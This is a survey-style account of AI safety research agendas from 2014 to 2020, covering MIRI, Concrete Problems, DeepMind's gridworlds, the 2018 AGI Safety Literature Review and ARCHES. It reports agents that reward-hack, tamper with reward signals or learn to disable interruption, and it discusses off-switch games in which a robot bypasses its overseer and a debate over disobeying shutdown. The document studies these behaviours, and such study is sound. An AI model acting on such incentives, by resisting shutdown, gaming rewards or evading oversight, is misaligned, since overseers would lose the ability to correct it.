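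Two more agendas followed in the summer of 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. A month later, MIRI released its second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight problems into small computer games.

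| Agenda | Problems |
|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | Realistic world-models; decision theory; logical uncertainty; reasoning about more intelligent successors; tolerance of designers' errors; value specification |
| Russell and colleagues | Economic effects; law and ethics; verification, validity, security and control of AI systems |
| Amodei and colleagues | Side effects; reward hacking; scalable oversight; safe exploration; distributional shift |
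| Taylor and colleagues | Noticing ambiguous training data; imitating humans; informed oversight; goals about the world, not the sensors; conservative concepts; impact measures; mild optimisation; removing incentives to deceive or seize resources |
| Leike and colleagues | Safe interruption; side effects; absent supervisor; reward gaming; self-modification; distributional shift; adversaries; safe exploration |

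### Theory first: MIRI's agenda of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein wanted topics that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help make AI safe and not just more capable, and that nobody could safely leave to AI systems. They called formal verification crucial for reliable software but left it out because many researchers already worked on it. Its omission therefore doesn't mean they rejected the survey's recommendation to attempt it.

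Four of the six topics concern how an ideal agent should reason. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays it, even though the copy will make the same move. To do better, the agent has to work out what would happen if its program did something it will not do, and nobody had a satisfactory definition of what would happen in such a case.

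An agent that designs a more intelligent successor has a related difficulty. It can't check the successor by predicting its every action, because a successor it could predict that well would not be more intelligent. It might argue that the successor reasons as it does, and that its own reasoning is sound. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a formal system powerful enough for arithmetic is inconsistent if it proves its own soundness.

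Error tolerance includes corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. One toy problem is to write preferences for an agent with an off button. If the agent values shutting down less than carrying on, it has a reason to protect the button from people, and if it values shutting down more, it has a reason to press the button itself. For value specification, Soares and Fallenstein imagine training examples that label happy humans good and suffering humans bad. A system might conclude that people want simple mechanical figures with happy faces, so it needs to notice where the examples are ambiguous and ask.

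They defend this abstraction by comparing it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody could run such a search, but it gave programmers an ideal for their shortcuts to approximate. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post, doubted that a useful theory of safety could precede capable machines, and had found even primitive prototypes immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The chess example does not settle whether the theory can come first, because computers already existed when Shannon wrote.

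Russell and colleagues took a much broader approach. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey had proposed the value learning scheme in the 2014 survey, and the physicist Max Tegmark ran the Future of Life Institute. They rejected the label "anti-AI" and said AI researchers have a duty to make the technology's effects beneficial. Their list is the only one of the five to include law and economics, though it treats them as subjects for research, not measures to adopt. Critch and Krueger later connected its section on law and ethics with their question of how AI can serve many people with different interests.

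### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues limited themselves to accidents, in which a machine learning system does harm that its designers did not intend. They thought talk of superintelligence often became speculative and imprecise, and that practical problems were a better starting point. Accidents would also matter long before AGI, because they do harm and because people would justifiably lose trust in the technology. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot.

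**Side effects.** A robot that earns reward only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything that it might damage. They might instead penalise the robot according to how much the room has changed from its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes made by people. It would be better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also be harmful, for example if the robot is holding something heavy. Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence, measured by how much information its actions could carry about the future. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

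Reward hacking occurs when a system earns reward without doing the intended task. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes instead of cleaning. Amodei and colleagues trace such failures to general causes, including imperfect sensors and measures of success that become unreliable once a system optimises for them. If they are right, fixing one reward function at a time will not be enough to prevent reward hacking.

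**Scalable oversight.** The best test of a cleaning robot's work might be how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, and a quicker measure, such as the amount of visible dirt, is easy to fool. The proposed research task is to train an agent that sees its true reward only occasionally, say in one episode out of ten, and must learn which easily measured signals predict it. Sweeping dirt under the rug would make visible dirt a less reliable signal, so the robot would have a reason not to do it. Later work on scalable oversight relied more on AI systems that help humans evaluate the work.

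**Safe exploration.** A robot has to try things to learn, but it should not try dangerous things, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Rules like this work when the dangers are few and known in advance, which is less likely for a system that runs a power grid.

**Distributional shift** occurs when a system meets situations unlike those in its training, and the system may be confidently wrong about them. Suppose 10 per cent of the robot's training images show the office at night, and it misreads 20 per cent of those but 2 per cent of the daytime images. Its error rate in training is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 per cent. If it then works half its hours at night, the rate will be 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 per cent. Its designers can predict this rate by weighting each training image x by p*(x)/p₀(x),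 where p₀ is the image's probability in training and p* its probability in use. Night images get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and daytime images about 0.56.

The method assumes that the correct reading of a given image stays the same, and the designers can't test this without correct readings from the new setting. It also fails for anything missing from the training data. A robot that has never seen a pet can't learn from reweighted data that it shouldn't wash the office dog with soap.

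### A second agenda from MIRI

In *New paper* (2016), MIRI said it would split its research time about equally between the agenda by Taylor and colleagues and the 2014 agenda. Jessica Taylor explained in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) that AGI systems might plausibly have much in common with existing machine learning systems.

Many of the problems are close to those in *Concrete Problems*. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network succeeds because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day, so it has learned only to measure brightness. They want a system that detects that it has no pictures of Soviet tanks under cloud and requests some. They say the underlying technical challenge is the same as in distributional shift.

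The main difference is the standard a solution has to meet. Taylor and colleagues consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. Several ideas in *Concrete Problems* would fail this test, including the trip wire, a deliberate weakness in the reward function that alerts people when an agent exploits it. Amodei and colleagues admit that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

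### One gridworld in full

*Concrete Problems* suggested building sets of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm. Leike and colleagues built such a set the following year. Each environment is a grid of at most ten squares by ten, and the agent moves one square at a time. The agent receives a visible reward, R, while a hidden performance function, R*, scores how well it does what the designers want. An environment poses a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same but something makes the reward hard to earn.

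The side-effects game is based on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A box stands between the agent and its goal. On the direct route, the agent pushes the box down to where it can't retrieve it. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could still push it back. R awards 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracts one point per move, wherever the box ends up. R* is the same except that it subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

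Suppose the direct route takes five moves and leaves the box in a corner, while the longer route takes seven. The visible reward is 50 − 5 = 45 for the direct route and 43 for the longer one, but the hidden scores, R*, are 35 and 43. An agent that maximises its visible reward will therefore trap the box to save two moves. An agent that stood still would disturb nothing but would score −100 when the game ended after a hundred moves, because R* measures whether the agent does its job as well as whether it acts safely.

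Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C improves its policy using the results of its current behaviour. Rainbow estimates the value of each action, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The researchers trained each algorithm for a million moves, repeated this twenty times with different random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect a high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score, because they ignored whether they could move the box back.

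This was the expected result, since neither algorithm could find out about R*. Leike and colleagues answer the possible objection that this makes the game unfair by arguing that designers will sometimes misstate what they want, and that an agent should follow the spirit of its instructions. They would not accept an agent trained on the hidden score as a solution, because they wanted something more general, such as a preference for reversible actions or a way to ask people for advice.

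In one of the other games, the agent can press a button that stops people from interrupting it. A2C learned to press it and Rainbow did not, as earlier theory had predicted. In another, a flask of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes it move mostly at random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards. A version of Rainbow that learned from its actual behaviour did not drink it. When a bridge over lava was moved by one square for the test, both algorithms failed badly, with average scores of −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C.

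### Links to the 2014 survey

Soares and Fallenstein do not include the 2014 survey in their references, and neither do Amodei and colleagues, who list 170 works. Leike and colleagues do not cite it in their text. Taylor and colleagues refer readers to Russell, Dewey and Tegmark for a general overview. The omission from Soares and Fallenstein's paper, MIRI's first agenda, is the most surprising, because MIRI had published the survey as a technical report a year earlier.

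Several of the survey's ideas do reappear. *Concrete Problems* suggests capping an agent's reward, which resembles Shulman's easily satisfied goals, and its trip wires resemble the survey's idea of placing tempting resources in forbidden places. It credits nobody for either idea, so the similarities don't establish that it drew on the survey. For isolating an agent from its reward signal, it cites a 2016 paper on containment that Yampolskiy co-wrote, which connects it to one of the survey's authors but not to the survey itself. Soares and Fallenstein credit Armstrong for utility indifference, the idea behind his entry in the survey, so both works draw on his idea.

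### What the change gained and lost

The agendas gave machine learning researchers something to test, and later works cite them as sources. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) reuses a DeepMind gridworld in which a robot must cross an island without touching the water. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes DeepMind's gridworlds among the field's benchmarks. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark paper, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses that paper's list to explain accident risks.

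Societal proposals mostly disappeared from these agendas. Amodei and colleagues say they strongly support work on policy, but their subject is accidents. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a superintelligence could put unprecedented power into a few hands, but they largely leave such questions aside. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves out the need to restrain careless developers as well as careful ones.

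Leike and colleagues also left out interpretability, formal verification, scalable oversight and problems involving several agents. They considered these technical problems important but omitted them because they found them harder to express as gridworlds.

The agendas also include little on how solutions would combine into a safe system. MIRI hoped that a system with all the features on its 2016 list would deserve much more confidence than a system with only one, and it saw the variety as a hedge in case some problems proved unsolvable. The hedge works only if the features can partly replace one another. Suppose each of the eight features has an 80 per cent chance of working, independently of the rest. The chance of success is about 17 per cent (0.8⁸) if safety requires all of them, while failure is extremely unlikely if any one is enough. A real system would fall somewhere between these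 extremes, depending on how the problems are related.

Mallah (2017) mapped the field, drawing heavily on four of the five agendas. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites all five and proposes a single line of research, in which an agent learns its reward function from its user.

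## 2018: the AGI Safety Literature Review

By early 2018, someone new to AGI safety had to read half a dozen research agendas that gave similar problems different names. Everitt and colleagues at the Australian National University wrote their review to help such newcomers and to show traditional AI researchers what the field was doing. They name the 2014 survey as the previous extensive one, say that the field had grown significantly since, and refer readers to the survey for more on policy. They don't credit it with a particular idea in either place, so these references don't show that it guided their work.

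Everitt and colleagues published a short version of the review at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a large general AI conference, and put a longer one online in May 2018. The conference version leaves out moral theory, brain-inspired designs, decision theory and a section headed "Other", which covers confinement, oracle AI and tripwires. It therefore contains almost nothing about external constraints, one of the three classes in the 2014 survey.

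The group's background also shaped the review. Hutter had developed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that could learn any computable environment. He and Shane Legg defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Everitt and colleagues like this definition because it measures what matters for control. If two agents have conflicting goals in the same environment, the one better at achieving goals will typically win. But the definition also directs attention to agents that maximise something, and most designs in the review are of that kind.

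### Seven clusters from nine lists

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* derived its categories by comparing nine lists of problems from eight organisations. Six lists came from published agendas: two by MIRI, one each by the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind and a group at UC Berkeley, and *Concrete Problems*, by a team from OpenAI and elsewhere. The review inferred the other three from recent papers by ANU, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It then linked related problems in a diagram. For example, MIRI's "error tolerance" and DeepMind's "interruptibility" both concern whether people can stop or repair a system, so they belong under corrigibility.

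| Cluster | Question | Examples from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | How can designers give an AGI the right goals? | Reward gaming; reward corruption; side effects |
| Reliability | Will it keep pursuing those goals? | Self-modification; decision theory |
| Corrigibility | Will it cooperate when people correct a mistake? | Error tolerance; interruptibility |
| Security | Can it withstand attackers and hostile environments? | Sandboxes; adversarial inputs |
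| Safe learning | Can it avoid fatal mistakes while it learns? | Safe exploration; distributional shift |
| Intelligibility | Can people understand its decisions? | Explainable decisions; informed oversight |
| Societal consequences | How will AGI affect law, the economy, politics and war? | The Future of Life Institute's list only |

The reviewers introduce the clusters as problems that appear in multiple agendas, but only one agenda covers societal consequences. Two of the clusters, reliability and corrigibility, can conflict, because a system that holds firmly to its original goals has a reason to resist anyone who wants to replace them. The Berkeley agenda supplied much of the material on security and intelligibility, although the reviewers remark that its connection to AGI had "all but vanished".

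They add five problems that had received less attention. An AGI might create subagents, such as copies of itself on other machines, which would keep running after people shut down the original. A system that consists of many copies also doesn't fit theories about a single agent. Those theories usually assume a clear boundary between an agent and its environment, whereas a robot is part of the world it acts on. A system that reasons about its own reasoning runs into paradoxes related to Gödel's theorems. (The conference version omits this one.)

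The fifth problem, malign belief distributions, comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An ideal reasoner would consider every computable hypothesis about the source of its observations. Some of these hypotheses contain simulated agents, which might have an incentive to influence anyone who relies on the reasoner's predictions. The reviewers say it is unclear how much this would affect a practical system. They include such esoteric problems because they think designers should guard against anything that is not guaranteed to go right.

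### Learning what people want from what they do

The review gives the most space to value specification. The reviewers hoped that machine learning could do some of the work of writing a reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and works out which reward function would make those actions a good choice. Abbeel and others used this method to teach a program helicopter aerobatics from a human pilot's flights, and the program eventually flew better than he did. It could do this because it learned what the pilot was aiming for as well as the movements he made.

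*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this method. The first is that a robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself. Giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising its owner's reward easily fixes this. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes the owner acts as efficiently as possible, as if the robot were not there, but this is often a poor way to teach. For example, someone who makes coffee quickly will not show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

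Their solution is a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the situation, on both players' actions and on a number θ that describes what the person wants and that only she knows. As in Dewey's value learning scheme, the robot updates its probabilities for θ as it watches her. Both players get more reward if the robot understands her better, so she has a reason to teach it and it has a reason to learn.

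One of their examples concerns paperclips, each worth θ, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 90 × 0.52 = 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, she gives up 0.04, but the robot concludes that she has no clear preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

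Finding the best pair of strategies is difficult in larger problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces to planning for a single agent that cannot observe everything relevant, which is still hard, but much easier than solving most games with hidden information. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts the standard planning calculation to take advantage of the person having full information, which the robot lacks.

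A more basic objection is that people do not always act rationally. Someone who loses at chess every evening could be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Everitt and colleagues report that Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot learn anything about what a person wants without assuming something about how she is irrational. Evans and others had built some typical human irrationalities into the learning program. That helps if the designers choose the right ones, but the program can't determine from behaviour alone whether they did.

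### Learning a reward from short clips

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is nothing like theirs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people to compare examples of behaviour. This began modern preference-based training, which uses reinforcement learning on a reward function learned from people's comparisons.

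Three processes run at the same time. An agent acts in a game or simulation and learns to maximise a predicted reward. The system selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says either which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. The system trains neural networks to predict a reward that fits all the comparisons so far.

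If the predicted rewards over two clips add up to r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). With totals of 3 and 1, this is about 88 per cent. If she chooses the second clip, training narrows the gap between the totals. The full version also assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the prediction to about 84 per cent and reduces the effect of careless answers.

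Contractors with no special expertise took three to five seconds over each comparison. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback, agents learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks without seeing the real score. On some tasks, these agents did better than agents trained on the score itself, possibly because people rewarded useful intermediate steps. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it's unclear how to write a reward function. The comparisons had to continue during training, or the agent could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

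The basic idea was older. Christiano and colleagues say they followed the approach of Akrour and others, who had asked people to compare whole runs in much simpler problems, and took their way of collecting comparisons from Wilson and others. They claim credit for making the method work with large neural networks. They also describe it as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can only state preferences. For their motivation, they cite Bostrom's book and the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems*, which shares two authors with their paper. The survey's entry on value learning resembles their method, but they did not credit it as a source.

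In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the agent first imitated human players and then used human comparisons to improve on what it had copied.

Everitt and colleagues thought comparisons probably require less rationality from people than demonstrations, because people may find it easier to state a preference correctly than to act on it. But comparisons cover what an agent has already done, whereas a person's actions also reveal what she wants to happen next. Comparisons also require people to be able to judge what they see. For tasks too complex for people to judge, the review mentions a proposal to have two AI systems debate which option is better.

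### Agents that tamper with their reward

An agent that learns its reward function could cheat in a new way, by influencing the training data so that it ends up with goals that are easy to satisfy. Everitt, Krakovna and others had found in 2017 that the incentive to corrupt the reward falls drastically if the agent can check its reward data against several sources.

Suppose a robot earns 3 points for a clean room, but a broken sensor in the cellar always reports 100. If the robot relies on that sensor alone, the cellar looks like the best place to be. If five independent sources rate the cellar and four report 3, the robot can use the median, and the broken sensor makes no difference. This stops working if the robot can interfere with three of the five sources. The study also found that human actions were much safer evidence than an ordinary reward signal, though cooperative inverse reinforcement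 learning could still fail in worrying ways.

Everitt and others showed that the argument that agents tend to preserve their present goals depends on three conditions. The agent must judge future plans by its present goals, it must be able to predict how changing itself would affect its behaviour, and its goals must not favour such changes. Many standard reinforcement learning algorithms fail one of the first two conditions, and a learned reward function may fail the third.

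For security, safe learning and intelligibility, the review relies mostly on experiments with existing systems. Katz and others had proved properties of neural networks with 300 nodes in eight layers. This was a breakthrough for formal verification, but the networks were tiny compared with any plausible AGI. Saunders and others had found that a standard agent makes about a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff in a game. They trained a second network on human examples to block dangerous actions, and it prevented every catastrophe in simple games and a significant fraction in harder ones. Researchers at DeepMind gave game-playing agents tests from psychology, and the results led to a simple improvement in one of the agents.

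### Three routes to corrigibility

The reviewers describe three ways of keeping an agent from resisting shutdown: indifference, ignorance and uncertainty.

The indifference approach develops Armstrong's idea from the 2014 survey. Suppose an agent expects 20 points if it carries on and 5 if someone switches it off. Its designers can add 15 points to the reward for being switched off. Both outcomes are then worth 20, so the agent gains nothing by guarding the switch or pressing it.

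An ignorant agent plans as if it will certainly not be shut down, so it has no reason to prevent shutdown. Some standard algorithms, including Rainbow from the gridworld tests, already do something like this. Armstrong showed that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense. Both also give the agent no reason to keep the off switch working, so it might break the switch by accident while doing something else.

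*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty can give an agent a positive reason to preserve its off switch. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it immediately, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and let her decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to her, and she always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone, even though the action is probably good.

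If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. Deferring is therefore better than acting if e is below 0.4, but not otherwise. With someone who is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 1, so the robot would do better to bypass her.

The robot also becomes harder to correct as it grows more confident. If it gives the action a 95 per cent chance of being good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. In this example, a robot defers when the person's error rate is lower than its own estimated chance of being wrong.

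Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its planned action could be either good or bad. They accept that a robot should sometimes ignore people, such as when a car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer her an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would do little of value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between too much uncertainty and too little.

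An important limitation of the model, which its designers acknowledge, is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could find out in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Researchers disagreed about whether it was a fault for a robot to ignore a shutdown command that it considered mistaken. Everitt and colleagues cite Milli and others, who see this as a feature, and Ryan Carey, who sees it as a bug. If the robot's beliefs about people are sound, disobedience protects people from their own errors. But if the designers made a mistake in its model of human wishes, the robot may be confident and wrong, which is when people most need to be able to shut it down. I find the second case more worrying for AGI because shutdown is meant to guard against design errors.

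### A tripwire made of negative rewards

Another approach is to build an agent that shuts itself down when it becomes capable enough. The longer version of the review includes a theoretical result from *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which studies AIXI and a related agent that already knows how its environment works. In these models, the probabilities of all possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and his co-authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing further. Death has a value of 0 because the agent receives no more rewards.

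Death is worth 0 to the agent. The agent therefore avoids death if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because nothing is worse, and prefers it if all rewards lie between −1 and 0, because nothing is better. For example, if the agent has ten steps left and expects a reward of −0.4 for each, carrying on is worth −4, so it chooses death. Adding 1 to every reward makes the steps worth 0.6 each, or 6 in total, while death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to carry on.

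This is surprising because adding the same amount to every reward does not normally change which behaviour is best in this framework. It does here because the value of death stays fixed while the other values rise.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire by leading an agent to destroy itself once it is intelligent enough to work out how. It would do so before it had improved itself enough to threaten people. Unlike other tripwires, this one doesn't require designers to specify a forbidden act and detect it.

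The proposal is tentative, and its inventors concede that a suicidal agent would be dangerous because it might do great damage while ending its own existence. Giving it a safe way to do so is a difficult design problem. The proofs about seeking and avoiding death apply only to the agent that knows its environment. AIXI has to learn about its environment, and the longer it survives, the safer it believes that environment to be, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an untried action would be fatal. No computer could run either agent exactly. The effect would also disappear if designers explicitly assigned death a sufficiently low value.

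### Public policy in 2018

Everitt and colleagues write that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist. Governments did have policies on AI in general, which mostly combined research funding with preliminary work on ethics and law. EU bodies and their industry partners had committed over 3 billion euros to AI and robotics. South Korea and Japan had started large investment programmes after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a human champion at Go. China had announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the United States, the Trump administration had abandoned its predecessor's work towards a federal framework and concentrated on military AI and cybersecurity. The reviewers were concerned about growing talk of an arms race.

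"AGI Safety Literature Review" cites experts who disagreed about regulation. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted a global regulator, while others feared that rules would reduce the benefits of AI and preferred public funding for safety research. Seth Baum thought researchers might look for ways round rules, and favoured measures that would make them want to build safe AI. For example, if researchers had publicly said that they cared about safety, colleagues could remind them when they fell short. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded, counterintuitively, that sharing information between teams could make an AGI race more dangerous.

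The reviewers report these recommendations without ranking them. They stress that companies, universities and professional bodies also make policy, through technical standards and internal guidelines as well as by lobbying governments.

### What had changed since 2014

| Idea | 2014 survey | 2018 review |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | The only promising top-down approach | Central to value specification |
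| Reinforcement learning | Unworkable as a way to make AGI safe | Most promising framework for building AGI |
| Human-like AGI | Some promise | Controversial; longer version only |
| Confinement | Useful first line of defence | Under "Other"; may help with limited AGIs |
| Oracle AI | Stepping stone | Under "Other"; may be safer than other types |
| Indifference to shutdown | Useful, but not enough alone | One of three routes to corrigibility |
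| AGI Nanny | Some promise, but may not work | Absent |
| Outlawing AGI | Not viable | Absent |
| Intelligibility | Not a category | One of seven clusters |

The 2014 and 2018 reviews differ less on reinforcement learning than they appear to. Sotala and Yampolskiy asked whether rewards could make an AGI safe, while Everitt and colleagues asked how people were likely to build one. Reinforcement learning could be the most likely route to AGI and still be a poor way to make it safe. Everitt and colleagues had seen it succeed at Go and Atari games when combined with large neural networks, but they still described many ways a reward could go wrong. The problem that worried them most, tampering, was close to the 2014 objection.

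Confinement became less prominent partly because the reviewers chose their categories differently. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected everything that people had proposed, whereas the 2018 clusters came from the work of eight organisations, which had few projects on confinement. The reviewers agreed with most writers in 2014 that a box might hold only less capable AGIs, but they added a new method in which developers could train an AGI in encrypted form. Its predictions and actions would also be encrypted, and only a person with the key could choose to read them.

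Intelligibility entered in the same way, through the Berkeley agenda's explainable decisions and MIRI's informed oversight. The clusters therefore show where researchers were putting their effort in about 2017, which may not be where it would do the most good. This origin also makes it harder to claim that the review influenced later work. If DeepMind published on interruptibility in 2019, for example, the review would match that work because the topic came from DeepMind's own list.

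### Criticism and another way to sort the field

In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), Carey, by then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, told engineers who wanted to work on AI safety that there were no great literature reviews of the field yet. When a reader asked about this, he said the 2018 review was OK because it covered a lot of ground, but he hadn't found its organisation satisfying. He didn't explain why, so this is only one informed reader's impression.

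In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite the review among landmark works that had to concentrate on particular designs, paradigms or levels of capability. They criticize safety researchers for usually studying a problem in one type of system, such as interruption in reinforcement learning agents, because this makes it hard to tell whether the problem would arise in other types or whether a different design would avoid it.

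They proposed sorting the characteristics of AI systems instead. They grouped the characteristics already known to matter under three headings: the system's internal features, how its environment affects it, and how it affects its environment. One internal feature is persistence, meaning that a system runs for a long time without a reset. A persistent system has more time to drift from its specification or to carry out a long-term strategy that its operator has overlooked.

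A broader list covers interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement. Interaction, for example, includes whether a system has inputs, outputs, both or neither, and when it can use them. An oracle that can send messages only after being asked a question differs from one that can send them at any time, though the 2014 and 2018 catalogues would put both under oracle AI.

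Sorting by characteristics is more useful to a developer than to someone looking for a research problem. A company deciding whether its home assistant should keep learning after sale can look under modification, where Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that a late change may make all earlier testing worthless. But the lists contain few solutions and don't rank the characteristics by how much danger each one adds. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say the lists are not exhaustive and present them as a complement to lists of safety problems.

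## 2020: twenty-nine research directions in the ARCHES report

Most of the designs in the 2018 review involve one agent and one person, such as the robot that lets its owner switch it off. Critch and Krueger doubted that solving this case would be enough. They expected that once one person could safely hand a task to a powerful system, other people would want a share in it and other companies would copy it, so that many systems would be acting for many people. ARCHES therefore sorts research by how many people and how many AI systems it involves.

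Andrew Critch worked at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and David Krueger at the Université de Montréal. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed human extinction at length, and they wanted to show researchers who already worried about it where they might start. They don't argue that extinction is likely, and they don't rank their directions. People would pursue many of the directions for other reasons. They discuss how each direction could do harm, because they say a list of only harmless ones would have been very nearly empty.

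### Prepotent AI

An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if people could not stop or reverse the change. The second condition must hold even if everyone suddenly agreed that the change should stop. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it. Without the second condition, the definition roughly matches what the grant-maker Open Philanthropy calls "transformative AI".

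Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as a system, whether or not the units cooperate or share designers. A thousand companies run by software could together be prepotent even if people could easily shut down any one of them.

ARCHES names three abilities that might be enough. A system might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts combined, copy itself faster than people could respond, or talk nations into giving up control of their resources. As evidence that words alone can do such damage, the report cites how much one man's speeches helped bring about the Holocaust.

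This is why they avoided the concept of superintelligence. Bostrom had defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, but a system with only one of the three abilities might be just as hard to stop. They also thought his argument that nobody could stop a superintelligence assumed something like a rational agent, and they wanted to avoid that assumption.

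On his web page for ARCHES, Critch describes prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence, which is not quite right for AGI. An AGI that matched one competent person at every task might still be easy to switch off, in which case it would not be prepotent. Neither property implies the other, because AGI depends on what a system can do, while prepotence depends on what would happen to the world if someone deployed it. Focusing on prepotence also has a practical drawback, since developers can test a system's abilities in a laboratory but cannot safely test whether humanity could stop it.

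ARCHES calls a prepotent system misaligned if people could not survive its deployment. This definition fits the report's exclusive focus on extinction and avoids the question of whose values the system should follow, but a system that kept people alive in misery would not count as misaligned.

Critch and Krueger also argue that misalignment is likely unless people work to prevent it. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. An unstoppable change to the Earth could violate any one of these human requirements. If there were ten such requirements, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being violated, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

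Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly kill a visitor. But developers would not choose a system at random, and they have to live on the same planet. Critch and Krueger concede that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they don't estimate it. They contrast the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems should be expected to fail with research on hazardous organisations that have run for decades without incident.

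### Nine types of risk

Critch and Krueger distinguish five ways someone could come to deploy a misaligned prepotent system (types 1a to 1e) and four social conditions that make this more likely (types 2a to 2d).

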